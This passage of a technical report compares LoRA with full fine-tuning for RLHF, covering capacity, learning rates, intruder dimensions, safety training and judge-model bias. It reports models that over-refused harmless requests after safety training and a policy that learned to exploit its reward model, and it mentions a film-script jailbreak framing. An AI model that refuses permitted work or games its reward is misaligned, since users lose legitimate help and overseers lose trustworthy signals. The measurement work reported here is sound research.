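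Adapting the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers does not guarantee a good result, though. The Hydra-RLHF and medical experiments both did this, and their results were mixed.

### Batch size

In supervised training on 10,000 reasoning examples, Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA's loss fell further behind full training's at larger batch sizes (the number of examples or responses averaged over before each weight update). At a batch size of 32, the gap was small and shrank over time. At larger sizes it persisted, and raising the rank did not help.

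The company attributes the gap to the product BA, which responds to training differently from a single matrix. Writing out one update shows a possible cause. If training changes B by ΔB and A by ΔA, the new product is

(B + ΔB)(A + ΔA) = BA + ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA

The gradients account for only the two middle terms, because each gradient is calculated as if the other matrix stayed fixed. They miss the last term, which comes from changing both matrices at once. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both equal to 1. Raising each by 0.1 increases their product by 0.21, close to the 0.20 that the gradients predict. Raising each by 1 increases it by 3, while the gradients predict 2.

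A larger batch means fewer updates for the same amount of data, so each update has to be bigger for the model to learn as much. Bigger updates make the last term matter more. He et al. leave this term out of their analysis because they assume a small learning rate. Full training has no such term, since it changes W directly. This explanation fits the observation that rank makes no difference, but the experiments don't isolate the term as the cause.

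The size of the penalty in RLHF is unknown. Google trained its policies on 128 responses per step, and Sun and colleagues trained theirs on 256, both well above 32. RLHF teams also have a reason to prefer large batches, because averaging over many responses reduces the noise in the reward. But a batch size that hurts LoRA in supervised training may not hurt it in reinforcement learning, where Thinking Machines Lab found no overall LoRA deficit. LoRA and full fine-tuning both achieved their best supervised loss with small batches, so a team free to choose its batch size may lose nothing by using LoRA.

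### Data volume

LoRA falls behind full training when supervised data contains more than the adapter can store. Thinking Machines Lab trained models on large collections of instructions and reasoning examples at ranks from 1 to 512. Each low-rank run initially followed the same learning curve as full training, then fell behind, with higher ranks falling behind later. The low-rank models kept learning but needed more examples for each further improvement.

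Training curves help distinguish an adapter that has reached its capacity from a learning rate that is too low. An adapter with too little capacity matches full fine-tuning at first and falls behind later, and a higher rank delays that point. A learning rate that is too low slows training from the first step, at every rank. A team that compares only final scores can't tell which problem it has, and may raise the rank instead of the learning rate.

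As a very rough guide for supervised training, Thinking Machines Lab recommends at least as many adapter parameters as there are tokens in the training responses. In an independent test, the model-hosting company Baseten (2025) trained models to write clinical notes, with about 1,000 output tokens per example. With 30,000 examples, or 30 million output tokens, ranks 1 and 4 began to lag behind full training, while rank 8 and above kept up. The guide gives a result of the same order: rank 10 on Llama-3.1-8B, where each unit of rank adds about 3 million parameters across all layers.

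The Reddit summaries contain far less data than that. At forty tokens each, the 92,000 preferred summaries come to 3.7 million tokens, and attention adapters in a model with 32 layers and width 4096 reach that many parameters at rank 4. Longer answers use up an adapter's capacity in fewer examples. SHP has about 349,000 training pairs, and if the preferred answers average 100 tokens, a model trained to imitate them would see 35 million tokens, about twice the number of parameters in the same adapter at rank 16.

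However, RLHF doesn't train the model to imitate those answers, and each preference label provides at most one bit of information. At the estimated two bits per parameter, even a rank-1 adapter in the same model could store six times as many bits as SHP has training labels. Filling a rank-16 adapter would take more than 33 million comparisons.

Google's results are consistent with this estimate. SHP was the largest of its text preference datasets, so a lack of adapter capacity should have shown up there first and hurt rank 1 most. Instead, the rank-1 reward model had the highest accuracy, 82.6%, compared with 82.0% for full tuning. The difference is small, but there is no sign that the adapter lacked capacity.

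Large datasets limit LoRA in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage before RLHF, particularly for assistants trained on millions of long answers. A team could train all the model's weights in SFT, or use a high-rank adapter, and still use a small adapter for reinforcement learning. The published preference datasets used for summaries, helpfulness and harmlessness are too small for adapter capacity to be a likely cause of failure.

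The evidence for these conditions varies a good deal, and most of the stronger results come from training without human preferences.

| Condition | Expected effect on LoRA | Strength of evidence for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Worse summaries, with no consistent effect on other tasks | Weak to moderate: one large gap on Reddit posts, which the learning rate may explain |
| Very low rank | Perhaps a few points lost on helpfulness | Weak: scores rise unevenly, and reward models show the opposite pattern |
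| Learning rate kept from full training | Slower learning, easily mistaken for limited capacity | Moderate: good evidence from supervised training and checked answers, but no published test on RLHF policies |
| Adapters on attention layers only | Worse results even with the same number of parameters | Moderate: the deficit appears in reinforcement learning on mathematics, but Google often matched full RLHF this way |
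| Large batches | Higher loss, whatever the rank | Weak: one supervised dataset |
| More data than the adapter can hold | Learning slows partway through training, sooner at low ranks | Strong for supervised training, but preference datasets are unlikely to reach this point |

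## Whether models with equal scores behave alike

With all these settings right, a LoRA policy may match the win rate of a fully trained one. The two policies could still behave differently on prompts outside the test, because LoRA and full training change the weights in different ways. He et al. cite instruction-tuning experiments in which LoRA shifted the model's token probabilities less than full training did. LoRA mostly changed particular places, such as how a sentence begins, and kept the model closer to its pretrained knowledge. A win rate on Reddit summaries doesn't measure how well a policy does arithmetic or how it responds to a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals).

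### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, looked for the difference in the weight matrices themselves. They used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix W as a sum of simple pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The singular vectors v_i and u_i are directions in the layer's input and output, respectively. The matrix multiplies the input's component along v_i by the singular value σ_i and outputs the result along u_i. The pieces are ordered from the largest singular value to the smallest, so the first few have the most effect. If σ₁ is 20 and σ₅₀₀ is 0.5, an input along v₁ produces forty times as much output as an equally large input along v₅₀₀.

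An intruder dimension is a singular vector of the tuned matrix that resembles none of the original ones:

max_i cos(y_j, x_i) < ε

Here y_j is a singular vector of the tuned matrix, the x_i are those of the original matrix, and ε is a threshold that the researchers varied. The cosine is 1 for two vectors in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. A vector can differ from all 4096 directions that together span a space, because a vector with equal components along all of them has a cosine of only 1/64 with each.

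Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the ten strongest singular vectors in each matrix. In LLaMA2-7B models tuned on mathematics or code, they found intruders after LoRA training at ranks up to 256 and almost none after full training. The LoRA model tuned on mathematics at rank 2048 had none. They also tuned RoBERTa, a much smaller model, on six classification tasks and found intruders at LoRA ranks up to 16.

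They then measured forgetting by testing LLaMA2-7B on three reasoning tests unrelated to the training data, and RoBERTa on predicting text like that in its pretraining. The LoRA models forgot less than the fully trained ones, even where the RoBERTa models had reached the same accuracy on the new task. But among the LoRA models, those with more intruders forgot more, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for LLaMA2-7B. The number of intruders had no significant relationship with accuracy on the new task, so they could not have been detected from the usual test score.

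To find out whether intruders cause forgetting, Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of the top intruder in each matrix after training:

W_new = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW is what LoRA added, and λ is the share of the intruder to keep. In a LLaMA2-7B model tuned on mathematics at rank 256, keeping 30% of each top intruder undid a third of the forgetting and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Strengthening the intruders made forgetting worse, and so did weakening an original singular vector of similar size. Intruders therefore cause some of LoRA's forgetting and contribute little to the new skill.

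LoRA forgets less than full training, even though it creates intruders and full training creates almost none. This is probably because full training causes forgetting through many small changes that don't show up as intruders. Counting intruders can help a team choose between two LoRA models, but it can't show whether a LoRA model has forgotten more than a fully trained one.

LoRA's advantage also depended on its settings. At high learning rates, it produced many intruders and forgot more than full training. With α fixed at 8 instead of twice the rank, accuracy on the target task was the same but the model forgot much more. When RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, with the adapter merged into the weights after each, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full training did, and the lowest ranks forgot them fastest.

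Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, explain why only LoRA creates intruders. According to their analysis, an intruder appears when the strongest piece of the update exceeds a threshold that depends on the layer's original singular values. Full training spread the update over roughly 385 directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 345 in Llama-3.1-8B, and the strongest piece typically reached less than 1% of the threshold. LoRA concentrates a comparable change in at most r directions, so its strongest piece can cross the threshold.

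Models differ greatly in how easily this happens. Rank-256 adapters put intruders in 91% of Mistral-7B's layers and in none of OLMo-2's. Mistral's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, fell from 62.6% to 53.4% after LoRA training on mathematics. When Xie and Alanwar halved the learning rate, the score fell only to 59.0%, and the model did no worse at mathematics. Halving the rate made little difference to Qwen, which had forgotten little at the original rate.

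This complicates the advice to give LoRA about ten times the learning rate of full training. A higher learning rate may help a LoRA policy match full training's win rate but also push more of its layers past the threshold. A team that chooses the learning rate by win rate alone would miss the second effect.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates intruders

These results on intruders all come from supervised tuning, and reinforcement learning changes weights differently. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on checked answers, including a pair of runs on Qwen3-14B-Base that performed similarly in mathematics. Reinforcement learning barely rotated the model's main singular directions, while supervised training rotated them much more. Intruders might therefore be rarer in RLHF.

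Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason to expect the opposite. They trained rank-16 adapters on eight Llama and Qwen models and measured how evenly each adapter's change was spread over its 16 directions. Their measure is the effective rank:

effective rank = exp( −Σ p_i log p_i ), where p_i = σ_i² / Σ_j σ_j²

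The σ_i are the singular values of the adapter's product BA. If all 16 are equal, the effective rank is 16. If one makes up 90% of the total and the other 15 share the rest equally, the effective rank is 1.8. Under GRPO, the effective rank fell during training at every learning rate tested. Under supervised training at moderate learning rates, it began to rise after about 25 steps.

The cause was the step in which GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. When the researchers trained models on their own correct answers, the adapters behaved as in supervised training without this subtraction and as under GRPO with it. PPO and REINFORCE also compare each reward with a reference level, so RLHF may concentrate its changes similarly, although the experiments didn't test this.

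According to Xie and Alanwar, an update of a given size is more likely to create an intruder if it is concentrated in a few directions. But reinforcement learning usually makes smaller updates, which are less likely to cross the threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues studied the adapter's change instead of the singular vectors of the tuned matrix, so their measurements don't show which effect is larger. A limited search found no count of intruders in policies trained against a reward model. Counting them requires only the weights from before and after training, so any group that has already trained both a LoRA policy and a full one could do it.

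### How far each method moves the policy

The KL divergence that RLHF penalises gives a more direct measure of change, because it compares the policy's outputs with those of the starting model. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper published by Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) asked whether LoRA limits this divergence without a KL penalty. For a network with one layer, they derive the bound

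KL ≤ μ(r) · e^μ(r), where μ(r) = √(rk) · ( ‖B₀‖·‖ΔA‖ + ‖A₀‖·‖ΔB‖ )

A₀ and B₀ are the adapter's starting matrices, ΔA and ΔB are their changes during training, ‖·‖ is the largest singular value, and k is the width of the input. The bound grows with the rank r, because a change confined to fewer directions can alter the output less. It is only an upper limit on the divergence, and the full derivation assumes that B starts with random entries, while standard LoRA starts it at zero.

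The experiments used GRPO to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 300 steps. Divergence rose with rank in all three, and ranks of 64 and above diverged about ten times as far as ranks of 16 and below. Accuracy hardly depended on the rank or on the penalty. Dropping the penalty saved 5 to 11% of training time on average, going by the times in the paper's tables. (Its text says 7 to 20%, but those figures match the savings in minutes.)

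Rottman and colleagues also ran full training on the 1-billion-parameter Gemma model. LoRA at rank 16 diverged about a tenth as far as full training did. Without the penalty, the fully trained policy's reward collapsed to zero, while LoRA's stayed just below 4, about the same as with the penalty. Sun and colleagues suggested that LoRA itself acts as a restraint, but they lacked the resources to run this comparison with full training. However, the reward in Rottman and colleagues' experiment came from checked answers.

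The learning rate may explain much of the result. Rottman and colleagues list one rate, 5e-6, for all their runs, and a rate that suits LoRA is usually too high for full training. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so an update about a third as large would cut the divergence to about a tenth. The medical experiment also showed that full training does not always collapse at this rate without a penalty. Each configuration in the Gemma comparison was run only once, so chance could also have contributed.

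Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book about training on small budgets, measured how much training changed a model's weights. Relative to the size of the original weights, full training changed them seven times as much as LoRA did. However, the full run trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, while the LoRA run trained a 32-billion-parameter model for 100. Longer training could explain part of the gap, and the difference in model size makes the rest hard to interpret.

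Verma's account of what full training damaged is more informative, because it includes a LoRA run on a 14-billion-parameter model. All the runs trained on mathematics, and the test was AIME, with the model writing out long reasoning before it answered:

| 14-billion-parameter model | AIME score | Training runs or seeds averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.458 | 4 |
| Full training, 200 steps | 0.222 | 3 |
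| LoRA, 100 steps | 0.467 | 4 |

Full training halved the model's score on competition problems, even though the model was being trained on mathematics. Verma attributes this to the layers that turn tokens into vectors and back, which full training changed and LoRA left frozen. But those layers changed less than half as much, relative to their size, as the attention and feed-forward layers. Repeating the full run with the token layers frozen would test the explanation. The full run also lasted twice as long, so LoRA might have done some damage had it run to step 200. According to one of the book's captions, full training also hurt safety, question answering and code, but the chapter gives no measurements of these.

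### Retained skills, jailbreaks and refusals

If LoRA does move a policy less, this could help or harm RLHF. The policy may retain more of its earlier knowledge, as the LoRA policy did in the AlpacaFarm biographies. It may also have less opportunity to exploit a reward model, though even a rank-1 policy learned to exploit one in Gernitis's experiment. But the policy may be under-trained for prompts the test doesn't cover. It might refuse a plain request for a burglary plan, as it was trained to, but comply when asked to write the same plan as a scene in a film script.

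Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They trained three open models to resist jailbreaks, using DPO on 4,000 safety examples. They also ran full training, but not LoRA, on those examples plus 12,000 helpfulness comparisons from Anthropic-HH. Each cell below gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded on the WildJailbreak test, then the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

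| Model | Before training | Full DPO, safety data | Full DPO, mixed data | LoRA DPO, safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 / 70.4 | 16.0 / 70.0 | 30.0 / 70.5 | 29.4 / 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 / 54.5 | 6.5 / 11.8 | 21.2 / 55.0 | 11.2 / 54.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 56.7 / 56.8 | 0.1 / 0.2 | 37.2 / 53.0 | 40.0 / 55.1 |

With safety data alone, LoRA preserved MMLU scores on all three models but stopped fewer jailbreaks than full training. The fully trained Mistral model stopped almost all of them and would have scored almost perfectly on a test of harmlessness alone, but it answered only 0.2% of MMLU questions correctly. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so lost knowledge can't explain this result, and the model must have been failing to give usable answers. Mou and colleagues read outputs from the fully trained Mistral and Llama models and found that both often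 refused harmless requests.

These results could come from LoRA applying the same training less strongly, so they don't show that it finds a better kind of solution. On Qwen, LoRA with safety data gave nearly the same result as full training with mixed data. On Llama, LoRA did better on jailbreaks. On Mistral, it did slightly worse on jailbreaks and much worse on two other tests. A comparison at several learning rates would show whether LoRA keeps more skill than full training at the same level of jailbreak resistance.

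LoRA did better with supervised training on refusals than with DPO. After this training, only 0.5% of jailbreaks succeeded against the Llama model, and its MMLU score stayed at 53.5%. Full training reduced jailbreak success to 0.05%, but MMLU fell to 9.3%. LoRA can evidently teach a model to resist jailbreaks that differ from those in its training data, so its weaker results under DPO probably don't come from a limit on what a small adapter can represent. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, across three model sizes, LoRA models were about as safe after safety fine-tuning as fully tuned ones and kept more of their ability in mathematics, science and code.

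Developers often repeat safety training as people find new jailbreaks, and the RoBERTa results suggest that damage could build up over successive adapters. Mou and colleagues saw little sign of this over three such rounds. MMLU fell by less than one percentage point on both Qwen and Llama, while resistance to jailbreaks kept improving. Three rounds of similar safety data may be less disruptive than six unrelated tasks. The trial doesn't show whether LoRA or full training degrades a model less over repeated rounds, because the full-training runs used DPO while the LoRA runs used supervised training on refusals.

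Excessive refusal is harder to assess because Mou and colleagues judged it by reading outputs and reported no rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) measures it, but in classifiers that label prompts as safe or unsafe, not in policies. On OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous, LoRA classifiers had higher over-refusal rates than fully tuned ones in three of four comparisons. The widest gap was 66.0% for LoRA against 45.7% for full tuning. In the fourth comparison, LoRA's rate was lower, at 29.1% against 34.2%.

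Retraining the same classifier with a different random seed typically changed its rate by 9 to 20 points. With the widest gap, a study that trained each classifier only once would get the opposite order about one time in five. Many of the RLHF comparisons described earlier used only one run per method. If policies' refusal rates vary as much, those studies couldn't have detected even a large difference.

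### Helpfulness and harmlessness in one policy

Google trained separate policies for helpfulness and harmlessness, so neither had to decide when to refuse. The harmlessness policy could refuse anything doubtful, and the helpfulness policy never lost reward for answering a dangerous question. LoRA could therefore match full RLHF on both tasks and still be worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

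A rank-1 adapter shows why this might happen. For an input x, it adds

ΔW x = b (a · x)

to the layer's output, up to a constant. The row a determines how strongly the adapter responds to the input, and the column b determines what it adds. Suppose that adding b makes a refusal more likely. A policy that refuses everything needs an a that responds to something all prompts have in common. A policy that refuses to explain how to kill a neighbour but explains how to kill a frozen computer program needs an a that responds to the difference between them. If the frozen model already represents harmful intent along a single direction, rank 1 is enough. If the judgement depends on several features at once, a higher rank may help, although a model with adapters in many layers can combine several rank-1 changes.

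Google's rank-1 policy could have reached its high harmless rate with either kind of adapter. Adding the separately trained helpfulness and harmlessness adapters together would also not show which kind it has, because neither was trained on prompts where the two aims conflict.

Two DPO studies mixed helpfulness and harmlessness data, one using LoRA and the other using only full training. In the LoRA study, the one of 7-billion-parameter models described earlier, Mistral's output became more toxic than before training. In the full-training study, by Mou and colleagues, the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks on Llama rose slightly, from 18.3% to 21.2%, though results on two other jailbreak tests improved. Mixed data can evidently weaken safety under either method, so Mistral's increased toxicity may have little to do with LoRA. The models and tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

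A joint test would train both kinds of policy from one SFT model, on prompts from both halves of Anthropic-HH, with a combined reward:

R(x, y) = w · r_help(x, y) / s_help + (1 − w) · r_harm(x, y) / s_harm

The two reward models score helpfulness and harmlessness. Dividing by s_help and s_harm, the standard deviations of their scores on the SFT model's responses, puts them on a common scale. The weight w sets the balance between the aims, and each method would use its own best learning rate. The researchers would then evaluate every policy on four kinds of prompt:

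- ordinary questions, for a win rate on helpfulness
- harmful requests, including jailbreaks unlike those in training
- harmless requests that sound dangerous, for the rate of excessive refusal
- tests of mathematics, knowledge and code, for retained skills

The comparison would need policies trained at several values of w. Suppose that at w = 0.5 the full policy wins on 62% of ordinary questions and has a harmless rate of 90%, while the LoRA policy scores 55% and 95%. LoRA may be worse at combining the two aims, or it may have reached a more cautious balance between them. Training at several values would give each method a curve of helpfulness against harmlessness, and LoRA would be worse if it won on fewer questions at every harmless rate. Comparing policies with equal KL divergence from the SFT model would also show whether any remaining difference is due to more than LoRA's tendency to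 stay closer to that model.

Training with five values of w, two methods and three seeds would take 30 runs, plus the search for learning rates. A well-equipped university group could finish in a few weeks, even if each run took several times as long as the hour that full training needed in the medical experiment.

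## Whether the scores can detect a difference

The scores of Google's largest LoRA and full policies differ by at most 2.3 points on any of the four text tasks. Sidahmed and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so readers have to estimate how large a gap could have gone undetected. On plausible assumptions, the scores rule out a LoRA deficit of around eight points or more on helpfulness, but not one of four or five.

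### Agreement between the judge and people

The Google group compared its judge model's ratings with human ratings on 50 samples. The two agreed 77.2% of the time on summaries and 90.7% on harmlessness. Neither figure corresponds to a whole number of samples out of 50, so the group may have averaged over several raters. If each figure rests on 50 independent judgements, the true agreement could be anywhere from about 64% to 87% on summaries and 80% to 96% on harmlessness.

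Random mistakes by a judge shrink the gap between two policies. Suppose that the judge picks the summary people prefer with probability a, whichever model wrote it. If people prefer a policy's summary on a share w of posts, the measured win rate will be

w_measured = (1 − a) + (2a − 1) w

When a is 0.772, the factor (2a − 1) is 0.544, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as a gap of 5.4 points.

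Google's judge can't have erred in quite this way, because under the formula a policy that people preferred on every post would have a win rate of only 77.2%, and both large policies scored about 87% on Reddit posts. Perhaps the 50 samples included many close pairs, or the human raters made some of the mistakes. The judge may also have favoured a quality that RLHF adds to summaries and that people value less. In that case the gains over the SFT model are overstated, and the comparison between LoRA and full RLHF depends partly on which policy has more of that quality.

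The judge agreed with people more often on harmlessness, in 90.7% of cases. However, it rated only 3.4% of the full policy's responses and 1.8% of the LoRA policy's as harmful, both well below the 9.3% of cases on which it and people disagreed. The judge may have been more accurate on the trained policies than in the check, particularly if the check included many borderline responses.

Raw agreement is also hard to interpret when most responses are harmless, because two raters who almost always answer "harmless" will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

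κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If the judge and the raters each called half of the responses harmful, p_e is 0.5 and an agreement of 90.7% gives a kappa of 0.81. If each called one in ten harmful, p_e is 0.82 and the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.48.

Newer judges can do well on this task. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of how the wording and language of a request affect safety, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge whether responses gave useful help with something harmful. A person labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreement between the two had a kappa of 0.86. The researchers deliberately included extra unsafe responses in that sample, which makes it a better check than a random sample, because a well-behaved policy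 produces hardly any unsafe ones.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that LLM judges recognise explicit harm such as violence fairly well but are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. Google's question to its judge covered both kinds of harm, so a policy that had learned to refuse requests for burglary plans but still gave reckless financial advice could have scored very well.

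If the judge's error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes doing this with a set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled. The usual correction for a yes-or-no measure is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the harmless rate, p is the share of responses that the judge labels harmless, and θ is the corrected share. The judge correctly labels a share q₁ of the harmless responses and a share q₀ of the harmful ones. If, hypothetically, it correctly labelled 99% of harmless responses and 80% of harmful ones, Google's figures of 96.6% for full RLHF and 98.2% for LoRA would become 97.0% and 99.0%.

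Now suppose that the judge wrongly flags 3% of the full policy's harmless responses and still only 1% of LoRA's, perhaps because the full policy discusses sensitive subjects at more length. The corrected rates are then 99.5% for full RLHF and 99.0% for LoRA, which reverses the order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when two models nearly tie, even a modest bias left after correction can produce a false winner, and that researchers should not assume a judge has the same error rates on both models. A sample of 50 is much too small to estimate its error rates separately for each policy.

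### Longer answers and heavier formatting

Length is one likely reason a judge might treat two policies differently. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that judge models prefer longer answers more strongly than people do. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges* (unrelated to the medical experiment of the same title by Liu, Harrington and colleagues), measured this preference in five judges. He used pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie.

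| Judge model | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Each number is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer or formatted answer, minus the share on which it picked the other. A judge at +0.44 that never declared a tie would choose the longer answer 72% of the time. Formatting (headings, bullet points and bold type) had a larger effect than length on four of the five judges. When two people compared 30 of the formatting pairs, they chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time.

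Such a bias often does little harm when researchers rank many models. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that evaluate speech, found that all its judges preferred longer responses, yet their ranking of the systems stayed close to the human one. The researchers explain that the bias mainly affects pairs of similar quality and did not favour any particular system.

A comparison of LoRA with full RLHF may meet neither condition. The two policies are meant to be close in quality, and full RLHF produced much longer answers than LoRA in the medical and AlpacaFarm experiments. A judge biased towards longer answers would favour full RLHF, so an equal score could mean people would slightly prefer the LoRA policy. Soumik did not test PaLM 2, so it's unclear whether Google's judge has this bias or in which direction it would have shifted the results.

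Stronger judges reduce these problems but don't remove them. Soumik's best configuration, Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detailed marking scheme and the answers shown in both orders, matched people's verdicts on 71.0% of 400 comparisons. Ties were allowed, which makes agreement harder to reach than in a choice between two answers.

### No human check on helpfulness

The group doesn't report how often its judge agrees with people on helpfulness, the task where LoRA trailed full RLHF by the most. Since the judge for that task predicts upvotes, a suitable check would compare its choices with real votes. The Stanford dataset's test set has 18,409 pairs of answers with known votes, so the judge's accuracy could be measured without hiring raters.

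That check would be incomplete, because people wrote all of those answers. A judge that predicts votes well on human writing could do worse at comparing two PaLM 2 policies, whose answers are probably much more alike. The judge's accuracy on close pairs therefore matters much more here than its accuracy on obvious cases. A sample of pairs in which the full and LoRA policies answer the same question would measure it directly.

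### Scores near the top or bottom of the scale

If a test is too easy, two policies can score about the same on it even when one is better. Every policy the group trained for harmlessness scores between about 96% and 98%, including the one based on the smallest PaLM 2, which is clearly much weaker on the other tasks. If the harmlessness test doesn't separate the smallest model from the largest, it is unlikely to reveal a modest difference between LoRA and full RLHF.

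LoRA also could not have led by more than 3.4 points, because full RLHF reached 96.6%. Harder prompts would move the policies' scores further apart. On the WildJailbreak test, the full and LoRA versions of Mistral that Mou and colleagues trained differed by 40 points, a gap that might have almost disappeared on ordinary harmful requests.

The smallest policies win on only about 6% of the helpfulness questions, whether trained with LoRA or full RLHF. Counting this as a match would be misleading, because both lose nearly every comparison, which leaves little room for one to do worse than the other.

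The 6% win rate suggests that the baseline was probably the SFT model of a larger PaLM 2. If the judge had compared these policies with an SFT model of the same size, both RLHF methods would have lowered the win rate from about 50% to 6%. If the group used the same baseline for summaries, LoRA's 16.7-point shortfall on Reddit posts at this size was a real loss rather than a difference between two failed training runs.

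Comparing both policies with a weak baseline also shrinks the measured difference between them. The reward model's formula gives the size of this effect, assuming that the chance of the judge preferring one model to another is σ of the difference between their quality scores. Suppose the judge would prefer the full policy's summary to the LoRA policy's on 55% of Reddit posts. The full policy's score is then 0.20 higher, since σ(0.20) = 0.55. If the full policy has an 87% win rate against the SFT model, its score is 1.90 higher than the SFT model's. The LoRA policy's score is then 1.70 higher than the SFT model's, which gives it a win rate of σ(1.70), or 84.5%. A ten-point gap when the policies are compared directly (55% against 45%) therefore becomes a gap of about 2.4 points when each is compared with the SFT model.

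Asking the judge to compare the LoRA and full-RLHF responses directly would avoid this. Detecting the 55% preference with 80% probability would then take about 800 prompts, compared with about 3,200 for each method if the judge compares each with the SFT model on separate sets of prompts. Both calculations use a 5% significance level and assume that the judge makes no further errors.

### The choice of metric and rank

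On chat messages, the method that scores higher at the smallest model size differs between versions of the Google paper. In the March version, the rank-8 LoRA policy has the higher summary quality score, 0.411 against 0.372 for full RLHF. In the revised version, full RLHF has the higher win rate, 33.7% against 31.7%.

The metrics measure different things, so a plain, accurate summary might have a high quality score and still lose a direct comparison with one that covers more of the conversation. The policies also changed, since the two versions list different learning rates for this task. Chance could be another explanation, as a gap of two points is only ten of the 500 test conversations.

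The choice of rank matters more for the headline result. LoRA's harmless rate of 98.2% comes from a rank-1 policy. The group used rank 16 for its headline results on the other three tasks. At that rank, LoRA's harmless rate is 96.4%, just below full RLHF's 96.6%. With rank 16 on all four tasks, LoRA trails full RLHF on three instead of two, though two of the three gaps are half a point or less.

A rough calculation suggests that picking the best of several ranks could account for about half of LoRA's 1.6-point lead. Suppose that four ranks are equally good, each with a true harmless rate of 97%, and that the judge scores each on 500 different prompts. The typical error in one score is then 0.76 points, and the best of the four scores will exceed the true rate by about 0.8 points on average. The inflation would be smaller if the judge used the same prompts for every rank, because an easy set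 of prompts would raise all four scores together.

The remedy is to choose the rank on one set of prompts and report the score on another. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, the study of prompt-safety classifiers, shows how much this can matter. It first searched for LoRA's best learning rate on its test data and gained 1.04 to 1.34 points. It then calculated that picking the highest-scoring rate would have gained 1.03 points by chance even if all the rates had been equally good, so it ran a new search on separate data.

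### How much chance can explain

A win rate comes from a limited number of prompts, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error of the difference between two win rates, p₁ and p₂, with n separate prompts for each method, is

SE = √( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / n )

Suppose that the judge evaluated 500 helpfulness prompts for each method, the size of the chat-message test set. Full RLHF won 63.0% and LoRA 61.3%:

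- p₁(1 − p₁) = 0.630 × 0.370 = 0.233
- p₂(1 − p₂) = 0.613 × 0.387 = 0.237
- SE = √(0.470/500) = 0.031, or 3.1 points
- 95% margin of error = 1.96 × 3.1 = 6.0 points

The 1.7-point deficit is therefore uncertain by about six points either way, so LoRA could be anywhere from about 7.7 points worse than full RLHF to 4.3 points better. On the same assumption, each of the four differences could be due to chance.

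| Task | LoRA minus full RLHF | 95% interval with 500 prompts per method |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | −0.5 points | −4.7 to +3.7 |
| Chat messages | +2.3 points | −3.1 to +7.7 |
| Helpfulness | −1.7 points | −7.7 to +4.3 |
| Harmlessness | +1.6 points | −0.4 to +3.6 |

These intervals are still somewhat informative. On helpfulness, the full policy gained 13 points over the SFT model, and the data would be very surprising if LoRA's true gain were under five. On Reddit posts, the interval gives LoRA at least 32 of full RLHF's 37 points. Averaged over the four tasks, LoRA leads by 0.4 points, with a 95% interval from −1.9 to +2.8. This is probably the best statistical case for parity in Google's figures, but a gain on other tasks could offset a real loss on helpfulness in the average, which also reflects the favourable choice of rank 1.

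The intervals cover only the uncertainty from which prompts were sampled. The final policy also depends on the random starting values of the adapter, the order of the data and the responses sampled during training. More prompts can't reduce this uncertainty, because they measure the same pair of trained policies more precisely without showing how another pair would have turned out. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* cites simulations in which comparing single runs of two methods leads to a false claim of improvement about one time in ten and misses three in four real improvements.

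### Why an equivalence test is needed

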